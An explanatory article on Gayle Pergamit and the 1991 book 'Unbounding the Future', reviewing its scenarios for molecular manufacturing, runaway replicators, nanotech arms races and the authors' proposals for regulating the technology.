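# Gayle Pergamit and "Unbounding the Future": Governing Nanotechnology Before It Arrives

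## What did Gayle Pergamit do, and what technology does the book describe?

*Unbounding the Future: The Nanotechnology Revolution* (1991) is a book for general readers about machinery that would make products by putting molecules exactly where a design calls for them. Nobody had yet built such machinery. The title page credits K. Eric Drexler and Chris Peterson, "with Gayle Pergamit", and the three share the copyright. They describe what the technology could do and how it might go wrong, and they argue that societies should start preparing before it arrives.

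The underlying idea was Drexler's. He told Mary Eisenhart in the interview *Nanotechnology* (1992) that, as an MIT undergraduate in the 1970s, he read about the molecular machines biologists were finding in living things and began to wonder what people could build with tools that could make such machines. In 1981 he published a paper arguing that chemists could design new proteins to serve as the first parts. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) presented the argument to the public. That same year, he and Peterson, who were married, founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit meant to promote the technology's benefits and prevent harm from careless or malicious use.

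Stewart Brand wrote the foreword to the 1991 book. He had edited the Whole Earth Catalog publications and had followed Drexler's ideas since 1975. Brand came from a circle of environmentalists for whom "technofix" was a dirty word, and he joined Foresight's board of advisers partly as a friendly sceptic, encouraging a few of the technical challenges. He also noticed that many laboratories were doing relevant work without knowing of one another, and urged Drexler and Peterson to bring the researchers together, which they did in October 1989 at the First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology in the Palo Alto area. In the foreword, Brand uses two words for what a world full of such inventions should be like, "careful" and then "carnival". He expected breakthroughs to speed up further breakthroughs, with wanted results and side effects colliding everywhere, and he thought the book gave part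 of the answer to how anyone could be careful in such a world.

Brand did not expect the book's stories to come true as written. He worked part-time helping corporations with scenario planning, in which planners write sharply different stories about the future and test their strategies against each one. The authors take the same approach in their opening chapter, *Looking Forward*, where they ask what would happen if molecular manufacturing replaced modern technology. They argue that readers lose little by considering the question even if this never happens, while early answers could affect extremely important decisions if it does. This argument requires only a fair chance that the technology will arrive, although the authors thought it almost inevitable.

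### Pergamit's documented work

The public record on Pergamit is thin, and most of it concerns people around her. Jim Epstein, who made *Before the Web*, Reason's documentary on the politics of the early online world, places her among the "High Tech Hayekians", a group of Silicon Valley technologists in the 1980s. They wanted to join computer science to the ideas of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that order can arise without a central planner. Drexler and Peterson also belonged to the group. Epstein describes Pergamit as the wife and business partner of Phil Salin, an economist and entrepreneur. Salin had co-founded ARC Technologies, which Reason's *In Memoriam* (1992) counts among the first private space launch companies. He then started the American Information Exchange, or AMIX, a dial-up market where people bought and sold advice on subjects such as real estate and software.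 The software company Autodesk acquired it in 1988. Neither account makes clear what Pergamit did in these businesses.

The book's chapter on costs quotes two people from the circle. Salin says that opportunities are never free, and John Walker, a founder of Autodesk, explains why computer makers would pay for molecular engineering. Salin died on 12 December 1991, less than three months after publication.

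It is not known how much of the text Pergamit wrote. A "with" credit usually signals a smaller or different share of the work, but the joint copyright suggests that she did more than edit. In reviews of *Unbounding the Future* (1991), Kirkus Reviews reported that she and Peterson had also collaborated on *Engines of Creation*, and Publishers Weekly treated the earlier book as the work of the same team. But the 1991 book's "Further Reading" list credits *Engines* to Drexler alone, and Pergamit and Peterson later called the 1991 book "our first book". The two probably helped with *Engines* but were not its authors. Nothing shows which of the three wrote which chapters of *Unbounding the Future*, so its arguments have to be treated as joint.

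Some descriptions call Pergamit a former president of the Foresight Institute, but the sources that name its presidents name other people. In 1992, Eisenhart identified Drexler as president. SVOD's profile *Christine Peterson* names Peterson, and the Foresight Institute's page on Allison Duettmann names Duettmann, who held the post until October 2026. Without a primary source for Pergamit, it is best not to repeat the claim.

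Her working partnership with Peterson is better documented. A 1997 biography of Peterson, preserved by Tech Insider (1997), calls Pergamit her "partner" and mentions that people knew their book with Drexler as "the nanotechnology book to give your mom". The two also ran what the biography calls a pseudo-business, Get-a-Life Services, for Silicon Valley people too distracted to pay their taxes or take a holiday.

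Pergamit and Peterson's second book, *Leaping the Abyss* (1997), grew out of their first. It lists Pergamit first this time and describes a method of group problem-solving called the DesignShop. In the preface, they explain that they learned from an email about a management seminar where participants were using the nanotechnology book to think more freely about the future and rework their companies' strategies. They called to find out how that could work, and so met Matt and Gail Taylor, whose firm, MG Taylor, ran the seminars. Pergamit and Peterson suggested that the firm write a book about its method, and the firm suggested that they write it instead. They had set aside a month for the book, but it took them two years.

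A DesignShop lasts three days. Participants spend the first half gathering ideas from many fields and widening the definition of their problem. They make no decisions until the second half. They build, test and redesign models while facilitators rearrange the room and keep the work moving. According to the acknowledgments, the two authors interviewed company sponsors and participants, asking where the process had failed as well as where it had worked. They also relied heavily on the Taylors' people, one of whom wrote the exercises after each chapter, so the book is an insider's account, not an independent test of the method. Two of its test readers, Chip Morningstar and E. Dean Tribble, came from the old circle around Salin. Foresight tried the method in May 1999, at a weekend for 200 people.

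### From a microscope tip to an assembler

*Nanotechnology* has since become a word for almost any work on very small structures, including the fine powders and coatings of materials science. Drexler was already complaining about this to Eisenhart in 1992. He pointed out that chip makers work from the top down, using large machines to carve ever smaller features. His bottom-up proposal starts with small molecules whose structure chemists already control exactly, and builds larger things from them without losing that control. This is *molecular manufacturing*, which means making products by using molecular machines to guide molecules into exact positions. In the opening chapter, nanotechnology means molecular manufacturing together with its products, and its promise is "thorough, inexpensive control of the structure of matter".

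The authors' favourite evidence that such technology can exist is a tree, whose leaves contain molecular machines that use sunlight to turn carbon dioxide and water into wood, without noise or toxic fumes. They had in mind something closer to an automated factory, with conveyor belts and robot arms, but a million times smaller and a million times faster. They did not propose to alter living things.

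*The Threshold of Nanotechnology*, the fifth chapter, uses a story about two invented universities, Brobdingnag and Lilliput, to show one of many possible paths from the laboratories of 1991 to nanotechnology. The Brobdingnag team starts with an atomic force microscope, which feels a surface with a very fine tip and can position that tip precisely. The tip cannot grip molecules, so the team attaches a fragment of an antibody, a protein the immune system uses to grip germs, as a socket for molecular tools. The chemists then make a dozen tools, each with the same end to fit the socket and a different chemically reactive end.

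To build something, an operator washes a liquid full of one kind of tool past the tip until a tool sticks in the socket. The operator moves the tip to the chosen spot and waits a few seconds while the tool reacts and leaves a few atoms behind. A fresh liquid then supplies the next tool. The method works because a molecule held in place reacts about a million times faster at the chosen spot than at the wrong one. This lets the team carry out 10,000 to 100,000 steps reliably, whereas protein chemists of the 1980s struggled to manage a hundred. These figures are consistent, since with one error per million steps, a build of 100,000 steps would be flawless about nine times in ten.

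The Brobdingnag machine costs as much as a car and takes hours or days to make a single molecule. It is worth using only when the molecule yields information, as a device that reads DNA does, or can improve the machine itself. So the chemists at Lilliput try to shrink the apparatus to molecular size. Their device positions its gripper with sliding molecular rods. Acid in the surrounding liquid makes the rods extend, a neutral solution makes them withdraw, and other molecules lodge in pockets along the way to stop them at the right distance. This is a crude *assembler*, a molecular machine that people can direct to build structures by positioning molecules. It works no faster than the Brobdingnag machine, but about a billion trillion of them would fit in the same space, and together they make a million billion times as much product for the same cost.

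From then on, researchers use their tools to build better ones. Later assemblers have several grippers and respond to flashes of coloured light, which removes the need for soaking and waiting. Researchers use these assemblers to build *nanocomputers*, computers of molecular size, which they then use to control better assemblers. In the story, factories can make almost anything this way about a decade later.

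*Unbounding the Future* claims that no step in all this requires solving a deep scientific puzzle, and that the difficulty is finding many solutions that work together. That is an engineering judgement, and a story in which every step eventually succeeds cannot support it. Some real progress did lie behind the claim. In 1988 Bill DeGrado, a chemist at DuPont, had designed a protein from scratch. Still, Drexler told Eisenhart that the tools for building his more advanced designs did not exist and would take many years. In 1996 Foresight offered a prize, eventually worth $250,000, for a working robotic arm and computing device at this scale. The institute's own history, which runs to 2016, lists the prize as unclaimed.

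### Replicators and the arithmetic of doubling

Even a few trillion assemblers would not fill a factory, so the sixth chapter, *Working with Nanotechnology*, introduces the *replicator*, a machine that can make copies of itself. The example comes from a 1988 course at Stanford University. It is smaller than a bacterium and contains a computer, mechanical arms, a motor and a tape of stored instructions. The tape directs the arms in building every part of the new machine except the tape, which a separate mechanism copies. The machine floats in liquid but builds inside itself, in a vacuum, where chemistry is easier to plan. A finished copy plugs the machine's opening until the next one is under way.

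The device has about a billion atoms, and each arm places about a million atoms a second. One arm would need 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, so a machine with more than one arm could plausibly finish in the book's quarter of an hour. Ten hours hold 40 such periods, and doubling one machine 40 times gives 2⁴⁰ machines, a little over a trillion.

In this design the doubling stops when the special chemicals in the bath run out, or when operators add a signal that switches the machines to making something else. A replicator that multiplied out of control in nature would be a *runaway replicator*, popularly called "grey goo". The authors expected industry to use replicators only to produce the first large batch of equipment, then discard them for faster specialised machines. Ralph Merkle, a computer expert at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, told the authors that replicators were like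 a general machine shop, which could make nails, but not as well or as cheaply as nail-making machines.

General-purpose assemblers remain useful for short production runs and for making the specialised machines. Their flexibility also makes them worrying, and Drexler had already suggested restrictions in *Engines*. One was the *limited assembler*, which can make only approved products and cannot copy itself. Another was the *sealed assembler lab*, a microscopic laboratory from which only information can leave.

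### Desert Rose Industries

The book describes the mature technology most fully through an imagined factory in the New Mexico desert. Carl and Maria Santos run Desert Rose Industries from a building the size of a four-bedroom house and make furniture, computers, toys and nearly anything else a customer orders. The plant has twelve vats, called "ponds", ranging in size from a kitchen sink to a small swimming pool. An underground store holds prefabricated parts too small to see.

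One morning the Red Cross asks for emergency shelters for ten thousand earthquake victims. The order arrives as software, in two copies. Carl checks that the copies match and carry the Red Cross's data stamp, and his desktop computer then passes the instructions to millions of nanocomputers in the ponds. Pumps fill three ponds with a milky mix of fibres, struts, motors and computers, along with larger machines called block-assemblers. The block-assemblers, which have jointed arms and sticky grippers, first link into a framework, because loose parts tumbling in a liquid could never line up into anything as large as a tent. Each one then picks parts out of the mix and snaps them together, a few thousand within seconds, until its small section is done. A crane lifts out folded tents the size of suitcases, each with beds, a bathroom and cooking facilities. By three o'clock the couple have shipped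 three thousand.

The book's description of Desert Rose addresses practical objections. General-purpose assemblers are slow and use a lot of energy, so the plant does most of its work with prefabricated parts, many of them made by specialised machines that use belts and rollers instead of arms. Even those machines can run only as fast as the plant can cool them. Snap fasteners weaken the tents, but the material is almost a hundred times stronger than steel, so the tents are still strong enough. The fasteners also let nanomachines take the tents apart afterwards and sort the pieces for reuse. The plant can also build more of its own equipment, so Carl and Maria could double its capacity in a few days, and once did.

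### Why the authors expected low costs

If machinery can make machinery, equipment stops being the main expense. *The Spiral of Capability*, the seventh chapter, estimates the remaining costs. A kilogram of product would need about a dollar's worth of simple chemicals and four dollars' worth of electricity (40 kilowatt-hours at the prices of the time). The authors assume for the moment that other costs are small, so the product would cost five dollars a kilogram.

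"Unbounding the Future" then applies the calculation to a solar-cell paint for roads. A layer a few millionths of a metre thick would cost five cents per square metre to make and, the book supposes, another five to spread and connect. To recover that money within a month, the owner would have to sell the electricity for about $0.004 per kilowatt-hour, a twenty-fifth of the price in the first calculation. With energy that cheap, factories could take their carbon from the air for a few cents a kilogram. Using the new prices in the original calculation reduces the result from five dollars to a little over twenty cents. The book says "lower costs lead to lower costs" because the cheaper paint then lowers the price of energy again.

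"Unbounding the Future" anticipates the comparison with nuclear power, which was once promised to be "too cheap to meter." It argues that this promise was absurd from the start because a reactor replaced only the source of heat, and the boilers, turbines and power lines cost as much as before. Molecular manufacturing, by contrast, would also make its own equipment. This is a good answer to the analogy, but it does not show that the road paint would work, and the whole spiral starts with the paint. The book also concedes that the costs of design, regulation and insurance can't be predicted. In the later rounds, when energy and materials are nearly free, those could easily be most of the price.

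*Unbounding the Future* derives nearly all the benefits it promises from cheap and exact production. In medicine, a five-dollar spray would carry ten billion molecular devices able to recognise the five hundred most common viruses behind colds and influenza. Other devices would find cancer cells by their molecular markers, and later ones would repair damaged cells and tissues. For the environment, the book foresees factories without waste, paved roads that replace oil and coal, and a troop of scouts earning a merit badge by tracking down an old chemical spill for clean-up. Wealth would spread because basic goods such as clothing and housing could become about as cheap as potatoes. *Limits and Downsides* adds that nanotechnology could do these things, but whether it will "depends on human action", and that careless or malicious people could use the same machinery.

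## What dangers did the authors foresee?

*Unbounding the Future* divides the dangers of nanotechnology into accidents and deliberate abuse. On accidents, the book's twelfth chapter asks whether well-meaning but fallible people can use the technology in ways that reduce harm to others, and the authors answer with "a clear yes". On abuse, it asks whether anyone can keep the peace once the technology has military uses, and they offer only "an apprehensive maybe".

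### Ordinary accidents and the oil spill

The authors expected ordinary accidents such as spills, poisonings and explosions to become smaller and rarer. Because people in richer countries live longer despite pollution and car crashes, the authors inferred that people have mostly chosen technologies that lowered their risks. They expected nanotechnology to continue the trend if people stayed watchful. Selective cleaning machines would replace the corrosive household chemicals that poison children. Factories would transform molecules in small amounts where people needed them, so there would be no big pressurised tanks to explode. In medicine, better sensors would reveal a treatment's side effects after it had damaged only a few cells.

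The authors conclude that nanotechnology could probably reduce the problem of industrial accidents in general, and their main support is a thought experiment about oil spills. They expect cheap solar energy to end the use of oil, but suppose it hasn't and work backwards from a polluted beach. Nanomachines could separate the oil from the sand and clean it off feathers. With cheap production, countries could stockpile clean-up equipment along the shipping routes and scoop up the oil before it came ashore. Layered, seamless hulls far tougher than steel could hit rocks at highway speed without leaking. Refineries at the wellhead and deep pipelines could even remove the need to ship crude oil. Any one of these would make oil spills a smaller problem.

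Tanker spills have become much rarer. ITOPF (2026), a shipping body that tracks them, recorded six spills of seven tonnes or more in 2025, with about 4,000 tonnes of oil lost. This decade's average is seven a year, far fewer than in earlier decades. GlobalSpec's *Oil spills are less common than ever. Why?* credits layers of prevention, and notes that single-hull tankers used to make collisions and groundings worse. So the authors were right that several barriers together can make an accident much less severe, though the industry achieved this without molecular manufacturing.

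A bigger problem is that the example applies a new technology to an old accident. The authors chose it because they did not want to guess how future machines might fail, so it can't show that those failures would be mild. According to *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* in The New Atlantis, people in nanotechnology policy later came to agree that the safety issue was what nanoparticles might do to health and the environment. The book's two chapters on dangers do not discuss it. This is hardly a failed prediction, since nanoparticles belong to the wider field of nanoscale materials, but it shows how a survey of familiar accidents can miss a new kind of hazard.

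### The runaway replicator

The authors accept that the worst case is possible in principle, though they doubt it could happen by accident. Someone could build a replicator the size of a bacterium, but tougher and able to eat almost any organic material. It could spread like pollen and "destroy the biosphere as we know it".

In the usual story, which *Unbounding the Future* names after an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, engineers build such a machine with a safeguard, perhaps a clock that shuts it off, and the safeguard fails. The book compares this to wiring a house with dynamite and relying on a safety catch. If the house exploded, the mistake would be installing the dynamite, though people might call the explosion an accident.

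The authors see little reason to build replicators that can survive in nature. At the 1989 Foresight conference, Ralph Merkle argued that a replicator able to live off natural compounds would be harder to design and less economical. Bacteria have to make all twenty amino acids and much else from whatever they find, and in a hostile world that flexibility is worth almost any loss of efficiency. A factory supplies the parts, so a machine that made them from scratch would waste time and energy. A plant like Desert Rose Industries could also expand without using any replicators. For industries that want them anyway, the authors suggest that designers rule out any replicator able to run on a substance that is plentiful in nature. Such a machine could no more run wild than a car could refuel itself on tree sap. The authors say that accidents can make a machine crash but don't give it complex new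 abilities.

The rule about fuel survived in safety guidelines that Foresight and its partners drew up around 2000. Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe these guidelines in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They recommend making replicators depend on an artificial fuel or on "vitamins" that do not exist in nature. The guidelines also call for encrypted blueprints, so that any copying error would scramble the instructions. Encryption guards against mutation, which the fuel rule does not address directly.

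All of this makes an accidental runaway replicator look unlikely, but it does not show that nobody would build one on purpose, or that every builder would follow the rule. The authors know this, and say that any effort to build such a thing should count as abuse. That is a fair use of the word, but it means their reassurance covers less than it seems to. Their claim that a little care can completely prevent these accidents leaves out the most worrying cases, which they have already classed as abuse.

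In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, later estimated how quickly runaway replicators could consume the living world. If heat were no obstacle, the descendants of a single replicator of about 70 million atoms, copying itself every 100 seconds, could do it in about two hours. But building a kilogram of replicators would probably release around 100 megajoules of heat, and half of all the building would happen in the final doubling. Building too fast would boil or burn the organic matter that the replicators needed. A population that warmed the Earth by only about 4°C, roughly the level that climate monitoring would detect immediately, would need some 20 months to finish. Faster replicators would run hotter and be easier to detect.

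Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could give early warning in every scenario he examined. In one scenario, however, airborne replicators live on sunlight and carbon dioxide, and instruments that measure sunlight would detect them only about three and a half hours before they reached full opacity. Dust monitors might detect them much sooner, but someone would first have to develop sufficiently discriminating ones. Early warning is also of little use unless defences are ready. Freitas agreed with the authors that such machines were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". He considered deliberate attacks harder to handle, because the replicators could multiply quietly before they did any damage.

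In 2004 Drexler and the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that systems without self-replicating machines would be simpler and more efficient. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler explained that he had sketched the worst case in 1986 because he feared the public would be too taken with the benefits to consider the risks. He now called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" and wished he had started earlier to describe a desktop factory with small rubber feet. The 1991 book had already said that factories could do without replicators and that accidents were not the chief danger, so his position had changed less than it may appear.

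Freitas and Merkle accepted that replicators were unnecessary but pointed out that people might build them anyway. They quoted the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which listed five abilities that grey goo would have to combine in one tiny package: moving around, protecting itself with a shell, carrying its own blueprints, breaking down random chemicals and building new machines from the results. Nobody would do all that by mistake, but the Center thought a blackmailer or the kind of irresponsible hobbyist who releases computer viruses might do it deliberately.

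These later writers don't provide a fully independent check on the book, because Merkle supplied its argument about factories, helped draft the guidelines, and commented on Freitas's calculations before publication.

### Deliberate abuse

The authors' optimism does not extend to deliberate harm. "The chief danger of nanotechnology isn't accidents, but abuse," they write. They tell readers who have found the book too good to be true that they can "breathe a sigh of relief", because this problem looks tough. ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* similarly leaves out spills caused by acts of war.

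The authors' main military worry was how fast weapons could be produced. Factories that could make almost anything, including more factories, could take a weapon from a working prototype to mass production "in a matter of days". Arms build-ups normally take years, which gives rivals time to notice and respond. The authors also mentioned programmable "germs" for germ warfare, which might or might not copy themselves. They thought either development could lead to war. They called the prospect of a nanotechnology arms race terrifying and hoped the end of the Cold War had made one easier to avoid.

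The twelfth chapter describes such a race in only a few sentences. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), written for a later Foresight conference, analyzes it more fully. Gubrud assumed that replicators might double in number every fifteen minutes. Each doubling a country missed would roughly halve its forces relative to its rival's, so an hour's delay would put it behind by sixteen to one. The race would slow only when both sides ran short of materials and energy, perhaps within a day, and until then neither could safely wait. The situation would still be unstable afterwards, because opposing machines would fill the same oceans and orbits at such close range that whoever struck first would gain a large advantage.

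Nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate because neither side could expect to escape retaliation. Gubrud thought nanotechnology could end this stalemate, since a country might use it to build shelters for its whole population, almost any number of interceptors, and insect-sized devices to sabotage enemy missiles. Each country's fear that a rival might do all this would be enough to start an arms race, even if none succeeded.

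Gubrud conceded that early systems would be slower and would need special facilities, so the timetable of hours applies only to a mature technology. He was also sceptical of one popular idea, a germ that kills people with particular genes. He thought such a germ was possible, but that it would endanger its makers, that defenders could probably stop it, and that it would be useless against an enemy whose war machine did not depend on people. If that is right, fast production of more ordinary weapons is the more serious of the book's two military examples, at least in a war between states. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a contributor to a mailing-list discussion argued that the first weapons to matter would be things like better jet fighters and mass-produced nuclear bombs, long before anyone could "dust the biosphere". The contributor added that the world would still have to get through that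 stage even if every detail of Freitas's paper were true.

None of these predictions has really been tested. Kosal wrote in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the suggested new class of weapons "remains to be realized". The case for putting abuse first therefore rests on reasoning about incentives, but it is still stronger than the case for accidental goo, because governments have always had reasons to want better weapons.

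The authors ranked terrorism lower, based on history up to 1991. Nuclear weapons had existed for decades and nerve gas was not difficult to make, yet no terrorist had destroyed a city with either, or even credibly threatened to. Governments, however, had used such weapons on the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and on the Kurds in Iraq. The authors argued that terrorism should not be the primary concern as long as nanotechnology was harder than making nerve gas. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The attack came nowhere near destroying a city, so the ranking holds up, but it showed that a small group could want such a weapon and make it.

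The authors did not expect the ranking to last for ever. They thought that as more designs became available, someone would work out how to combine them into a dangerous replicator, "if only out of sheer spite". They expected warning signs, because causes attract protesters before stone-throwers and produce letter bombs before car bombs. This describes political movements reasonably well, but a spiteful individual or the Center's irresponsible hobbyist may not belong to one.

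Governments could also abuse the technology at home. Cheap manufacturing would make surveillance equipment cheaper, and the authors remark that "the watchers themselves often aren't very well watched".

### Weaker ties between countries

The eleventh chapter, also in the Foresight Institute's online text, covers harm that could follow from peaceful uses. For example, a country that could make everything it needed from local materials would have little reason to trade. Economic sanctions would then have little effect, and export controls would do little to slow a military build-up. The authors call trade part of the "glue that holds nations together" and worry that molecular manufacturing would weaken it just when countries needed it to negotiate arms control.

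A scenario in Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, the book's thirteenth chapter, shows how the two problems could combine. Japan invests heavily in molecular manufacturing because it could free the country from dependence on foreign food, raw materials and politics. Europe watches with hostility and begins a race for the lead. Gubrud added that trade would decline just as the oceans, space and Antarctica became worth exploiting, giving countries something to fight over as they lost a common interest. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, repeats the argument that self-sufficient countries have less incentive to stay on good terms.

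The authors don't address how much trade restrains war, and they may exaggerate how far trade would fall. Elsewhere they suggest that the main cost of many future products could be the royalty paid to the designer. Countries might then stop buying one another's steel but still want one another's designs, which a government could withhold as a sanction.

### Jobs

The authors expected the greatest upheaval to be in employment, though they thought mass unemployment unlikely. A hundred and fifty years before the book, 69 percent of Americans worked the land. By the time it was written, only 3 percent did, and 69 percent worked in services or information. Falling costs had also created new work. People did little calculation when it required a trained mathematician, but cheap computers led to financial modelling, video games and a revival of the film cartoon. The authors expected molecular manufacturing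 to continue this pattern, moving people out of jobs that machines could do and into work such as teaching, entertaining, customising goods and making decisions.

The story of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early industrial revolution, suggests a less hopeful outcome. *Unbounding the Future* attributes their violence to sudden change that hit many people in one area at once, with no safety net. Modern societies do have unemployment benefits and retraining. But factories that can double their capacity in days could bring much more sudden change than the power loom did, and across many industries at once. The shift out of farming, by contrast, took generations. The hopeful forecast also assumes that people would keep their advantage in service and information work, which the authors treat as a reasonable guess.

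Even a smooth transition would leave people with time to fill. The authors quote Lester Milbrath, a professor of sociology and political science, who observed that "our society has never faced" the problem of how to occupy people who need to do little work. The nearest precedent they offer is the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, who competed for prestige by giving away more than their rivals could return. The authors would welcome a similar contest among wealthy donors if boredom became a problem.

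### Population and the duty to provide

The authors argue that population could keep growing even if technology made everyone rich, although rich populations tend to have few children. In their example, 99 percent of people keep their numbers level, while a minority of 1 percent with different values grows by 5 percent a year. The minority catches up when 1.05ᵗ = 99, after a little over 94 years, and is the majority within 95. After a thousand years it would be about 1.5 billion trillion times its original size, if nothing had stopped it.

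*Unbounding the Future* gives the real example of the Hutterites, a reasonably wealthy religious group in North America who averaged ten children per woman. If every child survived and had an equally large family, each generation would be five times the size of the last. A population growing 5 percent a year also increases fivefold in 33 years, roughly a generation, so that rate is extreme but not absurd. It is doubtful that the children would keep their parents' values for a century, and many might leave or choose smaller families. But slower growth would only delay the result. At 1 percent a year, the minority would still become the majority in about 460 years.

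The authors argue that if people could reproduce without limit, and a central power kept dividing all resources equally, each share would shrink until nobody had enough to live on. The same would happen with any beings that had a right to support and multiplied without limit, including animals and future artificial intelligences. They conclude that the duty to provide for a dependent being must rest with its "initiator", meaning the parents of a child, the owner of a pet or the designer of an artificial intelligence.

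The arithmetic rules out an unlimited promise to an unlimited number of beings, but not limited public support or a cap on how many dependent beings anyone may create. The authors note that many people regard having children as a basic right. That makes a cap on births hard to accept, but the objection is much weaker against a cap on artificial intelligences. Their rule also leaves unclear who should provide for a being whose initiator has died or run out of money.

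## How did the authors propose to govern the technology?

Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit wanted to restrict nanotechnology without banning it. They quote James C. Bennett, an entrepreneur and policy commentator, who said the challenge was to restrain the power-hungry without "either smothering development or creating an overbearing international regime". Their argument against a ban and the rules they preferred are in the book's twelfth chapter, which the Foresight Institute keeps online.

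### The argument against a ban

The authors could see why someone might want a ban. If human institutions are too incompetent to keep the technology away from aggressors and madmen, stopping it looks attractive. But a world without nanotechnology could be safer, and a campaign to bring that world about could still make matters worse. So their test question was "Would attempts to stop make things better?" Their argument that the answer is no runs roughly as follows:

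1. Many lines of research lead to molecular manufacturing, and many countries are able to pursue them.
2. Stopping one line of research, or all research in one country, would therefore not stop the technology.
3. A ban that held in every country and every laboratory would stop it, but nobody could enforce such a ban.
4. A ban that held only in some places would push the work into secret military programmes, and eventually leave it to the worst governments.
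5. So attempts to stop the technology would make things worse.

The evidence for the early steps comes from other technologies. When American regulators delay a drug, companies take the research abroad. Countries have very rarely given one another rockets or nuclear weapons, yet by 1991 at least eight could launch satellites and at least seven had exploded nuclear devices. A total ban on nanotechnology would have to work in the United States, Japan, the Soviet Union, China, Iran and the part of Colombia that the Medellín drug cartel controlled. As computers and microscopes improved, it would also have to work in suburban garages in Pittsburgh.

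The nuclear example supports the authors' argument less than it seems to. Nuclear weapons spread slowly, to seven countries in forty-six years, and many others that could have built a bomb did not. Nanotechnology might well spread faster, since it needs no rare materials, but the nuclear record suggests that governments can delay a dangerous technology for decades even if they can't stop it.

The authors thought that a campaign against nanotechnology would push research into secrecy, and that the more it succeeded, the more damage it would do. A moderate success would move research from public universities to corporate and military laboratories. A greater one would leave only classified programmes, and "a truly amazing success" would leave only those of repressive or hostile states. To win support, activists would play down the medical uses and tell horror stories about weapons. Military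 planners would hear these stories too, and even "the most morally honest countries" would then pay for secret research, for fear that someone else would develop the technology first.

This is a plausible account of how governments behave, but it leaves out a benefit of a ban. In the next chapter, the authors observe that classified programmes fall behind open ones because their researchers can't talk freely. If so, a ban that drove research into secrecy would also slow it down. Whether the delay was worthwhile would depend on who finished first and what everyone else did with the extra years. The authors don't weigh these factors against each other.

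### Approved products and sealed laboratories

The authors proposed rules loose enough to cause legitimate researchers little trouble, rather than a ban. Very tight rules would force people to break them to get anything done, which would encourage underground work and disrespect for the law.

They suggested dividing nanomachines into experimental devices and approved products. Once a device had passed inspection, limited assemblers could make it cheaply and in quantity, so people could have the products they wanted, from supercomputers to running shoes, without breaking any safety rule. Neither the products nor the assemblers would be able to copy themselves. Merkle told the authors that self-copying was the ability regulators should watch. He thought machines without it posed "no extraordinary problems" and that the agencies already overseeing medicine, commerce and the environment could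 deal with most of them.

Merkle's advice is better suited to runaway replicators than to the fast production of ordinary weapons, because a missile doesn't need to copy itself. An approval system could refuse to approve missiles, but the government running it would probably exempt its own.

The authors wanted researchers to have almost complete freedom to experiment inside sealed assembler labs, because the labs would be tiny. A few cubic microns can hold millions of molecular components, enough for a large laboratory. A centimetre-thick wall around a device one micron across is 10,000 times as thick as the device is wide. In the same proportion, a wall around a person 1.7 metres tall would be 17 kilometres thick. A spark of static electricity could incinerate everything inside the lab. A researcher in Texas could run experiments by network in a laboratory in Maine, which would keep its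 customers' work confidential and guarantee to regulators that only information ever left.

The sealed lab's wall may well contain what is built inside, but a researcher could still build "something deliberately designed to be dangerous", learn that it worked, and leave with the design. The design would be harmless only as long as nobody outside had an unrestricted assembler to build it with. The scheme therefore depends much more on controlling those assemblers than on the wall. The promise of confidentiality adds to the risk, because regulators might not know that a customer had finished a weapon.

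The authors did not expect these rules to hold forever. They thought it wise to assume that someone would eventually escape regulation and arms control and build new weapons. They hoped that by then the world would have protective systems adapted from two peaceful inventions, immune machines that guard the body and "ecosystem protectors" that do similar work outdoors. Developing these systems might take several decades of peaceful work, "or perhaps a few years of help from smart machines". The chief purpose of regulation was to "buy time" for this work. They called this by far the greatest challenge in the book and warned that failure could mean disaster. They added that any critic who found the book optimistic had not understood the paragraph containing this warning.

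The whole plan depends on defence eventually catching up with attack. The authors say there is "good reason to think" that medical and environmental machines could be adapted for defence, but they give little detail. Recognising the five hundred most common viruses is easier than recognising a new weapon designed to evade detection.

### Four stories about the future

The thirteenth chapter describes what different public attitudes might lead to. It starts with a baseline forecast, "Ordinary Expectations", which summarises conventional opinion in about 1990. In this forecast, technology hardly changes in fifty years, apart from faster computers that have few important effects. More countries learn to launch satellites and build nuclear weapons. The United States loses ground to East Asia, and the alliances among democracies loosen as the Soviet threat fades. Eventually pollution and scarce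 resources halt economic growth, and countries fight over what is left. The authors thought molecular manufacturing made that ending very unlikely. They kept only the forecast's first five to ten years as a backdrop and imagined nanotechnology arriving in perhaps ten to twenty years.

In the story of uncritical enthusiasm, environmentalists, industrialists, health campaigners and the poor all welcome the technology, and both laboratories and hobbyists build assemblers. Weapons soon follow, and a military group "with more cleverness than sense" builds a replicator that eats everything. The authors call this story absurd, because warnings were already in print and free societies argue about every great new technology. The ending is also hard to reconcile with the previous chapter, where they say that even armed forces would have negligible incentive to build such a machine.

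In the suppression story, arms control groups portray nanotechnology as almost purely military, some industries fear for their business, and unions fear for jobs. Legislatures pass laws against it, but by then journals have published the techniques for building primitive assemblers. Governments that can't trust one another start secret programmes, radicals work underground, and destruction finally comes from a source that no democracy controls. The authors support this by pointing out that the ability to build nuclear weapons spread from one country to a second in 49 months and to three more in the next fifteen years, even though each bomb needed large quantities of exotic material.

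In the story, an arms race begins between Japan and Europe even though no great power is particularly hostile. Japan keeps the methods behind its first assembler secret for commercial reasons. Europe does the same in the name of competitiveness, and the United States follows with money from its defence department. Each government's strategists keep finding ways for a country with better technology to strike first and safely. They can imagine defences, "but not in time". The story breaks off with neither the negotiators nor the weapons developers ahead. It is meant to show that ordinary trade rivalry and secrecy could produce an arms race that nobody wanted.

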